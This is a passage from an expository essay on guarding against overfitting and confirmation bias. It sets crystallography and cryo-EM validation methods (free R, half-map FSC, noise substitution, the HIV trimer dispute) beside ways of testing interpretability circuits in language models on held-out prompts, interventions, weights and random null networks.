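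Pražnikar and Turk tested the method on crambin, a small protein whose structure is known in very fine detail. They discarded the finest detail from the data and compared the refined positions with the known ones. The average error was 0.12 to 0.14 Å with the free kick and 0.15 to 0.42 Å with the standard method, depending on the size of the test set. The advantage was much smaller when the starting structure lacked most of the side chains, with errors of 0.29 to 0.34 Å for the free kick and 0.32 to 0.36 Å for the standard method. The free kick also gave lower and more consistent phase errors for the five proteins with 31 test sets at each size.

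These results are good evidence that the free kick is a better way to estimate phase errors, but weaker evidence against keeping a test set to check the result. Pražnikar and Turk could measure accuracy directly because they had reference structures, which a crystallographer working on a new protein does not have. Even in their free-kick trials, they used test reflections to monitor the refinement. Small random displacements also imitate the errors of a roughly correct atomic model, in which each atom is slightly out of place. Kicking the atoms of a backwards chain by a fraction of an ångström would not reveal that the chain runs in the wrong direction.

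Overfitting also remains common. In *Vagabond*, Ginn (2021) finds a strong bias towards it in almost all cases, whatever the experimental method, and warns that it can lead to wholly incorrect structures. Krause and colleagues use cross-validation to decide which parameters to include, then run a final refinement against all the reflections so that no data are permanently lost. Because this leaves no reflections to test the final atomic model, the evidence that it isn't overfitted has to come from the earlier cross-validation runs.

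## Testing circuits on held-out prompts and held-out interventions

Researchers can hold some evidence out of the search for a circuit and then test the circuit on it, much as crystallographers hold out data to compute the free R value. The easiest evidence to hold out is new prompts from the same template. New templates or kinds of input are a harder test, and interventions that the search never used are harder still. Researchers can also test the circuit against a different kind of evidence, such as the network's weights.

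### New prompts from the same template

A search for a circuit in GPT-2 small may keep some edges only because they help with the particular names in the prompts used for the search. These edges don't help on new prompts, so the circuit's score falls. Crystallographers use the free R value to detect the same kind of overfitting.

New prompts are much easier to get than new reflections, which are limited in number for any crystal. A program can write as many indirect object identification (IOI) sentences as a researcher wants, since 100 names alone give 9,900 ordered pairs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used 13,000 IOI prompts for discovery and 10,000 for validation, and drew its test prompts from another 100,000.

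With this many prompts, researchers can also measure how badly a circuit does in its worse cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many prompts this takes. Suppose a researcher wants an upper bound on the error that 95% of prompts stay below. The researcher draws n prompts, sorts them by error and takes the value 96% of the way up the list. This value is a valid bound unless too many of the prompts happened to be easy ones, so

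P(bound is valid) = P(fewer than 0.96n of the n prompts fall in the easiest 95%)

With 1,282 independent prompts, this probability reaches 95%.

Testing on more prompts can fix overfitting to prompts, but it can't separate two circuits that give the same answer to every sentence a template can produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction between estimation error, which better statistics can reduce, and non-identifiability, which depends on the questions researchers ask and the network they study.

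New prompts can also be less independent than they look. If a researcher splits generated sentences at random, the same names and templates appear in both sets, and an edge that responds to a quirk of one template will seem useful in both. Researchers can avoid this by holding out whole templates and whole sets of names, as crystallographers do when they keep both members of a Friedel pair in the same set.

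Donor prompts, which supply the replacement activations, are another source of leakage. If the search and the test use the same donors, the search can select edges that happen to work well with those donors. Zhang and colleagues kept their donors separate as well, but they generated all their IOI sentences from the same 15 templates.

A donor can even supply the circuit's answer. In one of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, GPT-2 small correctly answered "Stephen", but the circuit answered "Jacob", the repeated name, which also appeared in the donor sentence. The donor contained the repeated name in three of the ten worst cases in that test. A donor that contained the right name could instead make a circuit look better than it is.

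### Failures that an average hides

To look for bad cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 donors for each of three published circuits and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the whole network's. They first allowed any prompt to go with any donor, then repeated the test with donors matched to the prompts as in the original datasets. For IOI, this means that the prompt and its donor mention the same place and object.

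| Task | Matched donors: average | Matched donors: worst | Any donor: average | Any donor: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Completing Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the network were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean a probability of 0.6%.

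The results with unrestricted donors are hard to interpret. The paper argues that these donors are fair because Wang and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use the place or the object, so changing them should make no difference. But KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and the object can affect the probability of words such as "them", which the algorithm isn't meant to explain. The matched results are better evidence against the circuit. In all ten of the worst matched cases listed for IOI, the network gave the right name and the circuit gave the repeated one. Such cases are rare, since 99% of matched pairs had a divergence below 2.5. The Greater-Than circuit was much more robust, and its top answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases with unrestricted donors.

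Zhang and colleagues found a more systematic failure by separating the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. The network made only 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts, so a program that always gave the right name would match it 99.1% of the time without explaining how the network works. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit gave the network's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, although those circuits were chosen to match all of the network's probabilities.

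Errors might be hard to reproduce simply because their margins are small, so any slight disturbance could reverse them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. The gap in how well the two were reproduced shrank on several tasks other than IOI, but some of it remained for every IOI circuit.

They then looked for the missing parts. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and position to the published circuit raised the share of the network's errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, on 26,000 prompts they had not used in the search. Agreement on the network's right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. Raising the score of the repeated name, with the same drop in agreement on right answers, reproduced 20.4%.

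Some of the missing computation depends on the object. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original. For each of these, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". The circuit then gave the right name in 107 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had noticed that the circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and suspected that parts of the network outside it respond to romantic objects. The later experiment confirms that the object can affect which name the circuit gives, but it doesn't test that suspicion. The published algorithm can still be a good account of how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, but it doesn't explain most of the network's mistakes.

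### New templates and new kinds of input

The IOI dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used contains only eight objects, so prompts from it cannot show how a circuit handles any others. Testing on new kinds of input reveals circuits that rely on patterns in the template. In the copying study, for example, circuits found with common words did much worse on rarer ones.

An explanation can also predict which prompts the network will get wrong. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when the right name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design such sentences, though they acknowledge that someone could have found the same examples without it. The examples are also weak evidence for their circuit over a rival that uses different heads to detect repeated names.

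When a circuit fails on new inputs, it may have been wrong from the start, or the network may use a different mechanism for those inputs, in which case the circuit could still be right about the old ones. Researchers therefore need to state in advance which inputs an explanation covers. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. One common pattern was generalising from a single set of inputs.

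A prompt template is no longer held out once researchers use it to repair a circuit. If a circuit fails on a new template and they add the missing attention heads, they need another unseen template to test the repaired circuit. Even a test on unseen templates can't distinguish between circuits that give the same answers on both the old and new inputs.

### Comparing two circuits on the same prompts

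An invented example shows how little ordinary prompts may reveal about two good circuits. Suppose circuit A matches the network's answer on 970 of 1,000 held-out prompts and circuit B on 962. Because both ran on the same prompts, they can be compared one prompt at a time:

| | B matches the network | B doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the network | 940 | 30 |
| A doesn't match | 22 | 8 |

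The 948 prompts on which both circuits match or both fail say nothing about which is better. Only the other 52 count. If the circuits were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √52. The test statistic is therefore

z = (30 − 22) / √(30 + 22) ≈ 1.1

By the usual standard, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so there is no winner.

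More prompts could change this. If the same proportions held for 10,000 prompts, the counts would be 300 and 220, and z would be about 3.5. That would show that A matches the network slightly more often. But the difference of 0.8 percentage points could come from how well each circuit tolerates ablation, which can put a worse circuit ahead.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. A researcher who pairs 1,000 prompts with 1,000 donors gets a million results, but far fewer independent ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cautiously counted theirs as 1,000 independent results.

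### Interventions kept out of the search

Suppose that circuits A and B differ in how information about the repeated name reaches the end of the sentence. In A it travels through a head called P, and in B through a head called Q. The researcher chooses a second sentence that calls for the opposite answer and copies the output of P, Q or both from that sentence into the first. The two circuits make these predictions:

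| Output copied | Circuit A predicts | Circuit B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| P only | The answer switches | The answer stays the same |
| Q only | The answer stays the same | The answer switches |
| P and Q | The answer switches | The answer switches |

If copying P alone switches the network's answer in 180 of 200 trials, A is right 180 times and B 20 times. Then z = (180 − 20)/√200, or about 11.3. These 200 trials are far more informative than the 1,000 prompts because the circuits disagree on every trial. If the answer switches only when the researcher copies both outputs, the network has two sufficient pathways, and neither circuit is the whole explanation. If the answer never switches, both circuits are wrong about the route.

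Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the Backup Name Movers and the heads that push against the right answer. The simpler circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole network's, so it looked at least as faithful as theirs. They then ablated further sets of heads in both the simpler circuit and the whole network. The network's logit difference stayed much higher than the simpler circuit's, as one would expect if the network had backups that the simpler circuit lacked.

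Some new interventions do little to distinguish between rival circuits. In an experiment on a toy network, two subcircuits matched the full network equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. The experimenters then changed the values of individual nodes inside and outside the subcircuits. Only normal-range values at nodes inside the subcircuits clearly favoured one of the pair, which followed the network's changes slightly more closely. Extreme values at the same nodes barely separated the two, probably because the network's activation function flattens out at extremes. Normal values at nodes outside the subcircuits had little effect, so both subcircuits passed, while extreme values there made every subcircuit fail.

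A new intervention isn't always an independent test. If the effects of two heads add up, the results of ablating each one separately during the search already predict the effect of ablating both. A swap can also reuse donor prompts from the search. Researchers can write down each circuit's predictions before running a test, to avoid choosing a favourable test afterwards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests choosing the questions expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

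Some rival explanations give the same final output under every interchange intervention. Suppose a network multiplies two positive numbers, x and y, by storing 1/x and then dividing y by it. A rival explanation says that it stores x and multiplies y by it. If a researcher copies the stored value from an input where x is 4, that value is 1/4 in the network and 4 in the rival explanation, but both output 4y. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case and attributes the matching results to interchange intervention accuracy comparing only final outputs.

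### Checking each step of an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues propose a set of conditions, which they call axioms, for testing the intermediate steps as well. Researchers must first supply two translations for each step. One turns the network's activations into the terms of the explanation, and the other turns those terms back into activations. Four tests then follow:

| | One step alone | All steps from the input |
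|---|---|---|
| Read the activations | Starting from the network's current value, does the step predict the next one? | Does the explanation reach the same value as the network? |
| Replace the activations | Does the network's answer stay the same when the step's result replaces its own? | Does it stay the same when the explanation has computed everything so far? |

Each test has an error rate ε, the probability that a random input fails it. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With no failures in n inputs, the upper end is about 3/n.

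Researchers can break the tie between x and 1/x by restricting the translations. A linear translation can't turn 1/x into x for more than two values of x, because no three points on the curve y = 1/x lie on a straight line. Without a restriction, the tie remains, but the translation itself has to do part of the computation.

The main demonstration used a small transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten conditions on five true-or-false variables, such as "the first is true or the third is false". The network outputs whether any setting of the variables satisfies all ten, and it was right 99.76% of the time. According to the explanation, the first layer groups the symbols into conditions. Then 34 neurons in the second layer check different settings of the variables, and the network outputs yes if any of these neurons is active enough.

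Palumbo and colleagues compared two accounts of the 34 neurons. In the simpler account, each neuron has a list of settings and becomes active if any of them satisfies the conditions. In the more complex account, some settings can also keep a neuron inactive. For example, one neuron responds to a particular setting in the simpler account, but in the more complex one only if a second setting fails.

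| Test, running the explanation from the input | Simpler account: error | More complex account: error |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The network's final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A researcher who checked only the final answer would choose the simpler account, though it is clearly worse at describing what the neurons do. Even the more complex account gets at least one neuron wrong on almost a fifth of inputs. The good results for the final answer also depend on a favorable choice of value for active neurons. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but set it to 2 when they put the explanation's result back into the network. When they used 0.5 as both the threshold and the value, 13.5% of answers changed under the simpler account and 24.9% under the more complex one.

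Tests that run all the steps from the input are necessary because small errors can build up. If each step is wrong at most 1% of the time, the error is guaranteed to be at most 20% after 20 steps, and after 100 steps there is no useful guarantee. To see how an early error spreads, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the conditions from the explanation's first step with random ones. About 9.6% of inputs then contained a wrong condition, but the error in the final answer rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%, so most of the errors introduced did not show up in the output.

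The results also depend on which conditions count as equal. The first step made no errors on the test inputs if "a or b" counted as the same condition as "b or a", but its error rate was 84.9% if the order mattered. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because the rest of the network hardly responds to it. In general, though, a loose definition of equality can hide a real difference between the explanation and the network.

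These tests can also miss errors in networks with redundant parts. If two components carry the same information, a wrong explanation of one may pass because the other keeps the network's output correct. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* proposes replacing several components at once, but there is no efficient way yet to run the most general version of this test.

Palumbo and colleagues didn't apply the full set of tests to Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit because the published account doesn't specify how the network combines signals from several heads with the same role, or exactly what information the S-Inhibition Heads pass on. Two researchers could fill these gaps differently and both claim support from the same circuit.

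### Evidence from the weights

Every test so far runs the network on a sample of inputs. The weights can sometimes show what it will do on all of them. In the first layer of the 2-SAT network, the score that determines how much attention one symbol pays to another depends only on the two symbols and their positions. Palumbo and colleagues could therefore calculate the lowest score that a relevant symbol could receive and the highest score that each other symbol could receive. The relevant symbol's share of the attention is then at least

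e^(lowest relevant score) / (e^(lowest relevant score) + Σ e^(highest other score))

where the sum runs over all the other symbols. By adding up the shares for a whole condition, they showed that most of the attention goes to the condition being read, whatever the input. The first condition is an exception, but there the remaining attention goes to an opening bracket that carries no useful information.

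This kind of evidence can refute an explanation that fits every sampled input but fails on a rare one. It can also rule out a proposed connection if the weights make its effect negligible. Only 35 of the 512 neurons in the second layer had a non-negligible weight on the answer, and one of those was almost never active enough to matter. An explanation that relied on any of the other 477 would be wrong, however well it matched the recordings.

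Weights are independent evidence for an explanation only if the explanation didn't come from them and the analysis doesn't assume it. Palumbo and colleagues' study of the second layer partly fails this requirement because, to make the calculations manageable, they used the standard representation of each condition from their account of the first layer. Their separate tests of the first layer support this shortcut, but any error in that account would carry over into the analysis of the weights.

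Even someone who knows all the weights may still have to choose between simplified descriptions. With the first layer represented in this way, the input to each of the 34 neurons is a constant plus one fraction for each attention head. The numerator and denominator of each fraction are weighted counts of the conditions in the input. Both accounts of the neurons approximate this formula, and the better choice depends on whether the explanation has to predict the neurons' behavior or only the answer.

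## How cryo-electron microscopy guards against finding its own template

Held-out data can reveal that an explanation fits the noise in the measurements used to build it. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) has a further problem because researchers usually need a rough picture of the molecule before they can combine their measurements. That picture can reappear in the result even if the measurements contain only noise. Researchers run a similar risk when they search a network's activations for the variables of an algorithm they have already proposed.

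### Averaging thousands of noisy images

In single-particle cryo-EM, researchers freeze many copies of a protein in a thin layer of ice and image them with an electron beam. They don't need a crystal, and the images record the phases that X-ray measurements lose. But electrons quickly damage the protein, so the beam has to be weak, which makes the images very noisy. Each image has a signal-to-noise ratio between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis* (Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues, 2022).

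Averaging helps because the noise differs from image to image while the protein stays the same. Averaging 10,000 images of the same view would raise a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 to 100. But the copies of the protein lie in the ice at different angles, so researchers first have to estimate three angles and two shifts for each image.

Ramlaul, Palmer and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating local over-fitting during single particle reconstruction with SIDESPLITTER*, describe the usual reconstruction method, projection matching. A program starts with a rough three-dimensional map of the protein, called the reference, and computes how it would look from many directions. It assigns each microscope image the orientation of the computed view it most resembles, then combines all the images into a new map, which becomes the reference for the next round. Palmer and Aylett (2022) explain in *Real space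 in cryo-EM* that any noise left in the map becomes part of the reference, and the program can no longer distinguish it from the protein.

### Einstein from noise

*High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) describes an early warning from 1992, a simulation in which researchers aligned 128 images of pure noise to a picture of six discs and got an average that looked strikingly like the discs. The best-known version uses a photograph of Albert Einstein. A figure reprinted in *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with Helen Saibil, shows his face emerging from 1,000 images of white noise.

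The procedure has two steps. For each noise image nᵢ, the program finds the shift rᵢ at which the image best matches the photograph. It then averages the M shifted images:

average = (1/M) · Σ (nᵢ shifted by rᵢ)

Without the shifts, the light and dark specks would cancel out and leave a uniform grey. But the program moves each image to where its light specks happen to fall on the light parts of Einstein's face. The match is slight in any one image, but every image is aligned to the same face, so averaging preserves the matches while the rest of the noise cancels. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) explains in statistical terms that each shift depends on the noise it is applied to, so the shifted noise no longer has to average to zero.

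To estimate the effect roughly, suppose each image has 10,000 pixels of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the program tries 1,000 alignments per image. Suppose also that the photograph is scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. The match score at any one alignment is then random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best of 1,000 independent scores is about 3.24 on average. The averaged image therefore contains the photograph at a strength of about 3.24, however many images there are.

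The remaining noise has a total size of √10,000 = 100 in one image and √(10,000/M) in the average of M images. For 1,000 images this is 3.16, so the correlation between the average and the photograph is

3.24 / √(3.24² + 3.16²) ≈ 0.72

| Noise images averaged | Correlation with the photograph |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 |

These figures are somewhat too high for a real photograph, because nearby shifts give similar scores, so the program has fewer than 1,000 independent chances. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) derives the strength for very large images as √(2 log d) times the noise level, where d is the number of possible shifts. For 1,000 shifts, this gives 3.72 times the noise level and a correlation of 0.76, close to the estimate above. The formula is exact only in the limit of large images, and it assumes a picture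 without strong large-scale patterns.

For smaller images or other pictures, Balanov and colleagues proved a weaker result. The phases of the average converge on those of the template, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of images, but the amplitudes may remain different. Phases determine where edges and contours fall, so the false face is still recognisable, and it becomes clearer as more images are collected. The proof assumes Gaussian noise with a regular structure, but the average stays positively correlated with the template for almost any kind of noise.

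Choosing which images to include can have the same effect. A cryo-EM picture, or micrograph, shows many particles scattered across the ice, and programs often find them by searching for patches that resemble a template. Suppose a program searches pure noise and keeps the best-matching 1% of patches. Their mean score is about 2.67, so averaging 1,000 of them gives an image that has a correlation of 0.64 with the template, even if the program never shifts a patch.

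### The HIV trimer dispute

This became a practical concern in a dispute about Env, the protein that HIV uses to enter human cells. Env is the virus's only target for neutralising antibodies, so vaccine designers want to know its shape. It is a trimer, made of three copies of a unit with two parts, gp120 and gp41. In *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), Youdong Mao and colleagues described a map at about 11 Å resolution that showed a cage-like structure with an empty space around the central axis. They published another structure with a central cavity in *PNAS* in 2013.

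Three microscopists objected in the same journal. Richard Henderson explained how picking particles with a template can turn noise into a convincing three-dimensional map, and Marin van Heel demonstrated the effect on micrographs of random noise. Sriram Subramaniam also challenged the result, in *Structure of trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins* (2013). According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question was whether the images contained the protein at all. Mao and colleagues defended their structures in *Reply to Subramaniam, van Heel, and Henderson* (2013).

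Other groups soon published structures that conflicted with the reported cavity. Grant, in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work*, reported that three papers from late October 2013 had found similar structures, and that some scientists wanted the earlier paper retracted. One came from Subramaniam's own group. That paper's abstract, reproduced by Proteopedia, describes a map at about 6 Å resolution with three gp41 helices at the core of the trimer, where Mao and colleagues had found a void. Another, *Cryo-EM structure of a fully glycosylated soluble cleaved HIV-1 envelope trimer* (2013), reached a resolution of 5.8 Å.

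The groups had not all studied the same form of the protein. Mao and colleagues used the precursor, before an enzyme cuts it into gp120 and gp41, while the 5.8 Å structure was of a cut, soluble version bound to an antibody. Some of the disagreement could therefore have reflected real differences between the proteins. But Pan and colleagues (2020) later studied Env with its membrane-interacting parts and found that it closely matched the soluble structures from both cryo-EM and X-ray crystallography. The X-ray evidence is especially useful because crystallographers don't align thousands of noisy images to a reference, so the same alignment error could not have produced the agreement.

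The later structures are strong evidence against the cavity, but they don't show how the error arose. Running a method on noise tests it more directly. *Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach* uses a view of the HIV trimer to pick "particles" from micrographs of pure noise, then aligns them from several different starting references. If a procedure produces a trimer from noise, a trimer from real micrographs is weak evidence that the protein was there.

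### Comparing independent halves

The usual safeguard in cryo-EM is to divide the images at random into two half-sets, make a map from each and compare the maps. Like a crystallographer's density map, a cryo-EM map is a sum of waves, with shorter waves describing finer detail. The Fourier shell correlation (FSC) measures how well the two maps agree at each level of detail:

FSC(r) = Σ F₁(i) · F₂(i)* / √( Σ |F₁(i)|² · Σ |F₂(i)|² )

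The sums run over all the waves i in shell r, which have about the same wavelength. F₁(i) and F₂(i) are complex numbers that give the amplitude and phase of wave i in the two maps, and the asterisk means the phase changes sign. An FSC of 1 means the maps match perfectly at that level of detail, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. The FSC is normally near 1 for coarse features and falls for finer ones. Researchers usually report the resolution as the wavelength at which the FSC drops below 0.143.

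That threshold comes from an estimate of how well the map made from all the images would correlate with a perfect, noise-free one:

C = √( 2 · FSC / (1 + FSC) )

When the FSC is 0.143, C is 0.5. The estimate assumes that the two half-maps have only the true structure in common.

For many years, researchers commonly broke that assumption by aligning all the images to one reference and splitting them only at the end. The Einstein example shows the problem. If a program aligns 1,000 noise images to the photograph and then averages them in two groups of 500, each average contains the photograph at a strength of 3.24, plus separate noise of size √20, or 4.47. The correlation between the two averages is

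3.24² / (3.24² + 4.47²) ≈ 0.34

This is well above 0.143, although the images contain no signal.

To prevent this, *RELION* (Scheres, 2012), a widely used cryo-EM program, splits the images in half at the start and refines a separate map from each half. It compares the two maps after every round and uses the FSC to filter out unreliable detail. It combines the halves only when refinement has finished, and never uses the combined map as a reference. Researchers call this procedure the "gold standard".

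Chen and colleagues note that the field had known about this solution for at least 12 years without widely adopting it. Some researchers worried that a reference made from half the images would give less accurate orientations. The older method also made results look better than they were, which could impress colleagues and referees.

Splitting the images in half seems to have reduced accuracy very little, because alignment depends mostly on coarse features, which half the images usually show almost as well as the full set. Scheres compared the new procedure with RELION's earlier one on 5,053 images of the protein GroEL. The new map agreed with the known crystal structure down to 8.7 Å, and the old one only to 10 Å.

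Researchers can also keep fine detail out of the alignment, much as crystallographers hold out reflections for R-free. In one study cited by Chen and colleagues, researchers aligned images of the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase using only features coarser than 15 Å, and the resulting map still reached a resolution of 8.7 Å. Because the program never used the finer detail for alignment, it couldn't have fitted noise there.

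Half-maps can also be used to test an atomic model. In *Tools for macromolecular model building and refinement into electron cryo-microscopy reconstructions*, Brown, Long and colleagues (2015) adjusted the structure of a bacterial RNA molecule to fit one half-map of a related molecule from yeast. They then calculated the FSC between the adjusted structure and the other half-map to check that they had not fitted noise found only in the first.

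### Replacing fine detail with noise

Chen and colleagues proposed a test that works even when a procedure doesn't keep the halves separate. Researchers copy their images and, in the copy, replace detail finer than a chosen resolution with noise. They can take the noise from an empty area near each particle or randomise the phases, and Chen and colleagues got very similar results with both. They then process the original and altered images in the same way. Since the altered images contain no real fine detail, any correlation between their half-maps beyond the chosen resolution must come from the processing.

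If FSCt is the correlation for the original images and FSCn the correlation for the altered ones, the corrected value is

FSCtrue = (FSCt − FSCn) / (1 − FSCn)

For example, if the original images give 0.50 and the altered ones 0.30, the corrected value is 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. Subtracting alone would give 0.20, which is too low. The formula divides the power in a shell into real structure (29% in this example), noise that the processing has built up in both halves (21%), and random noise that differs between them (50%). The altered images have no structure in that shell, so the share of built-up noise rises to 21 parts out of the remaining 71, or 30%.

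The formula assumes that the processing builds up about as much noise from the original images as from the altered ones. Replacing too much detail makes the altered images harder to align, and the comparison can then be falsely reassuring. If too little is replaced, there is hardly any signal to test. Chen and colleagues suggest starting the replacement at the resolution where FSCt falls to 75 or 80%.

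The method was tested on 43,758 images of the enzyme beta-galactosidase. When RELION kept the two halves of the data separate, the altered images gave no correlation beyond the 10 Å cutoff, and the map had a resolution of 6.4 Å. When another program, Xmipp, aligned all the images to a single reference, the resolution appeared to be 6.3 Å, slightly better than RELION's, but correcting for overfitting changed it to 7.0 Å.

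Chen and colleagues also found that the test could detect errors caused by masks, which researchers use to remove the empty space around a protein. A mask with a sharp edge adds the same false detail to both half-maps, which raises their FSC.

Sorzano and colleagues argue that the formula relies on an approximation too crude to recover the true signal-to-noise ratio, and regard the test as a measure of how well a procedure resists overfitting. They also point out that RELION randomises the phases of the finished maps instead of the original images. This happens after alignment, so it can't reveal noise that the alignment has built up.

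### Errors that both halves share

Refining two half-sets of particles separately keeps the noise in one from influencing the other, but both maps can still contain the same error. If researchers pick all the particles with the same wrong template, or start both refinements from the same wrong map, the two maps can agree closely and both be wrong. Sorzano and colleagues write each half-map as the true structure V plus an error, V + ΔV₁ and V + ΔV₂. Similar errors raise the Fourier shell correlation between the half-maps, and if they are large enough, they can bring it close to 1 even when both maps are far from V.

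Wrong symmetry can cause the same error in both half-maps. If a protein's subunits differ slightly but researchers tell the program that they are identical, both half-maps will lose the differences. The alignment program can also introduce a shared error. When one view of the reference has more images assigned to it than the others, its average becomes less noisy. This makes it seem closer to almost any new image, so the program assigns it images that belong to other views.

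Sorzano and colleagues conclude that the gold standard is neither sufficient nor necessary to avoid bias. They argue convincingly that it is insufficient, and Chen and colleagues had already warned that noise substitution doesn't detect bias from the starting map either. The argument that the gold standard is unnecessary is weaker. It rests partly on an experiment in which Sorzano and colleagues reshuffled the images between the two halves in every round and saw no obvious sign of overfitting. The experiment shows that strict separation isn't always needed, but doesn't show when researchers can safely skip it.

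They also argue that cryo-EM has too many measurements for ordinary overfitting to be the main problem. For example, 100,000 images of 200 × 200 pixels contain 4 billion values, compared with 8.6 million unknowns in the map and the alignments. This comparison overstates the information in the images, since each pixel is mostly noise and neighbouring pixels are correlated. But it supports their view that wrongly estimated orientations do more harm than too many adjustable parameters.

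To find such errors, Sorzano and colleagues recommend processing the same images with several different algorithms, or at least running one algorithm several times. In their experiments, two algorithms could disagree about the orientation of up to half the images. When two estimates disagree, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the algorithms may share a bias.

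The FSC can also hide local errors because, like R-free, it averages over the whole structure. Ramlaul and colleagues found that noise built up in poorly resolved parts of a map even when the halves were kept separate. A flexible part of a protein gives a weaker signal than a rigid one, so a filter based on the average lets through too much noise there. They reduced the problem by filtering each region according to its own signal, without sharing local information between the halves.

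### Tilting the specimen by a known angle

A tilt-pair test checks the particles' estimated orientations against an angle known independently of the map. Researchers image the same particles twice, turning the specimen by that angle in between. A program then uses the map under test to work out each particle's orientation separately in the two images. If the map is broadly right, the difference between the two orientations should match the turn.

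If the images contained only noise, the best-matching orientation in one wouldn't predict the best match in the other, so the differences between the orientations would be scattered. Chen and colleagues found that the differences for beta-galactosidase clustered around the known axis and angle. Unlike a high FSC, this clustering can't arise simply because two halves of the data share the same template.

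The test works best for the overall shape of a molecule, at resolutions coarser than about 15 Å. It is much less informative about fine details, because a map can have small errors and still give nearly correct orientations. The second image is also less reliable than the first because the particles have more radiation damage by then.

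## Checking the method on random networks and on known circuits

Researchers can check an interpretability method by running it on a null network, one known to lack the mechanism in question, usually because its weights are random. They can also build a network with a known mechanism and see whether the method recovers it.

### Probes on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a null-network experiment with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.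 The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a result with null networks instead of with guessing. The researcher picks a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and repeats the whole analysis on B null networks. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

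If 4 of 100 null networks match the trained network's score, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty null networks are enough for a significant result if none of them matches the trained network's score.

Probes for sentiment did not do significantly better on any layer of trained BERT than on 100 random versions of the network, although they beat guessing on every layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did significantly better only on the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information. A layer can contain it without beating the random versions, because much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and survives a pass through random layers.

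A third experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them, to see what those layers add. It predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers increased it slightly. The trained network seems to build up information about location, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

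### Significance tests for circuits

The same test works for a circuit search if the score is the circuit's faithfulness to whichever network it came from. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed tests specifically for circuits, which check whether the circuit preserves the network's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains any unnecessary parts. The strictest versions compare the circuit with an ideal one, and more lenient versions compare it with random circuits from the same network. Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The ones built into a network by hand met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

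When two rival explanations both score significantly higher on the trained network than on random networks, their scores on the random networks can still help to compare them. Suppose explanation A scores 0.95 on the trained network and averages 0.90 on random ones, while explanation B scores 0.90 and averages 0.55. A scores higher on the trained network, but B's score depends much more on what that network learned.

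### Features in random transformers

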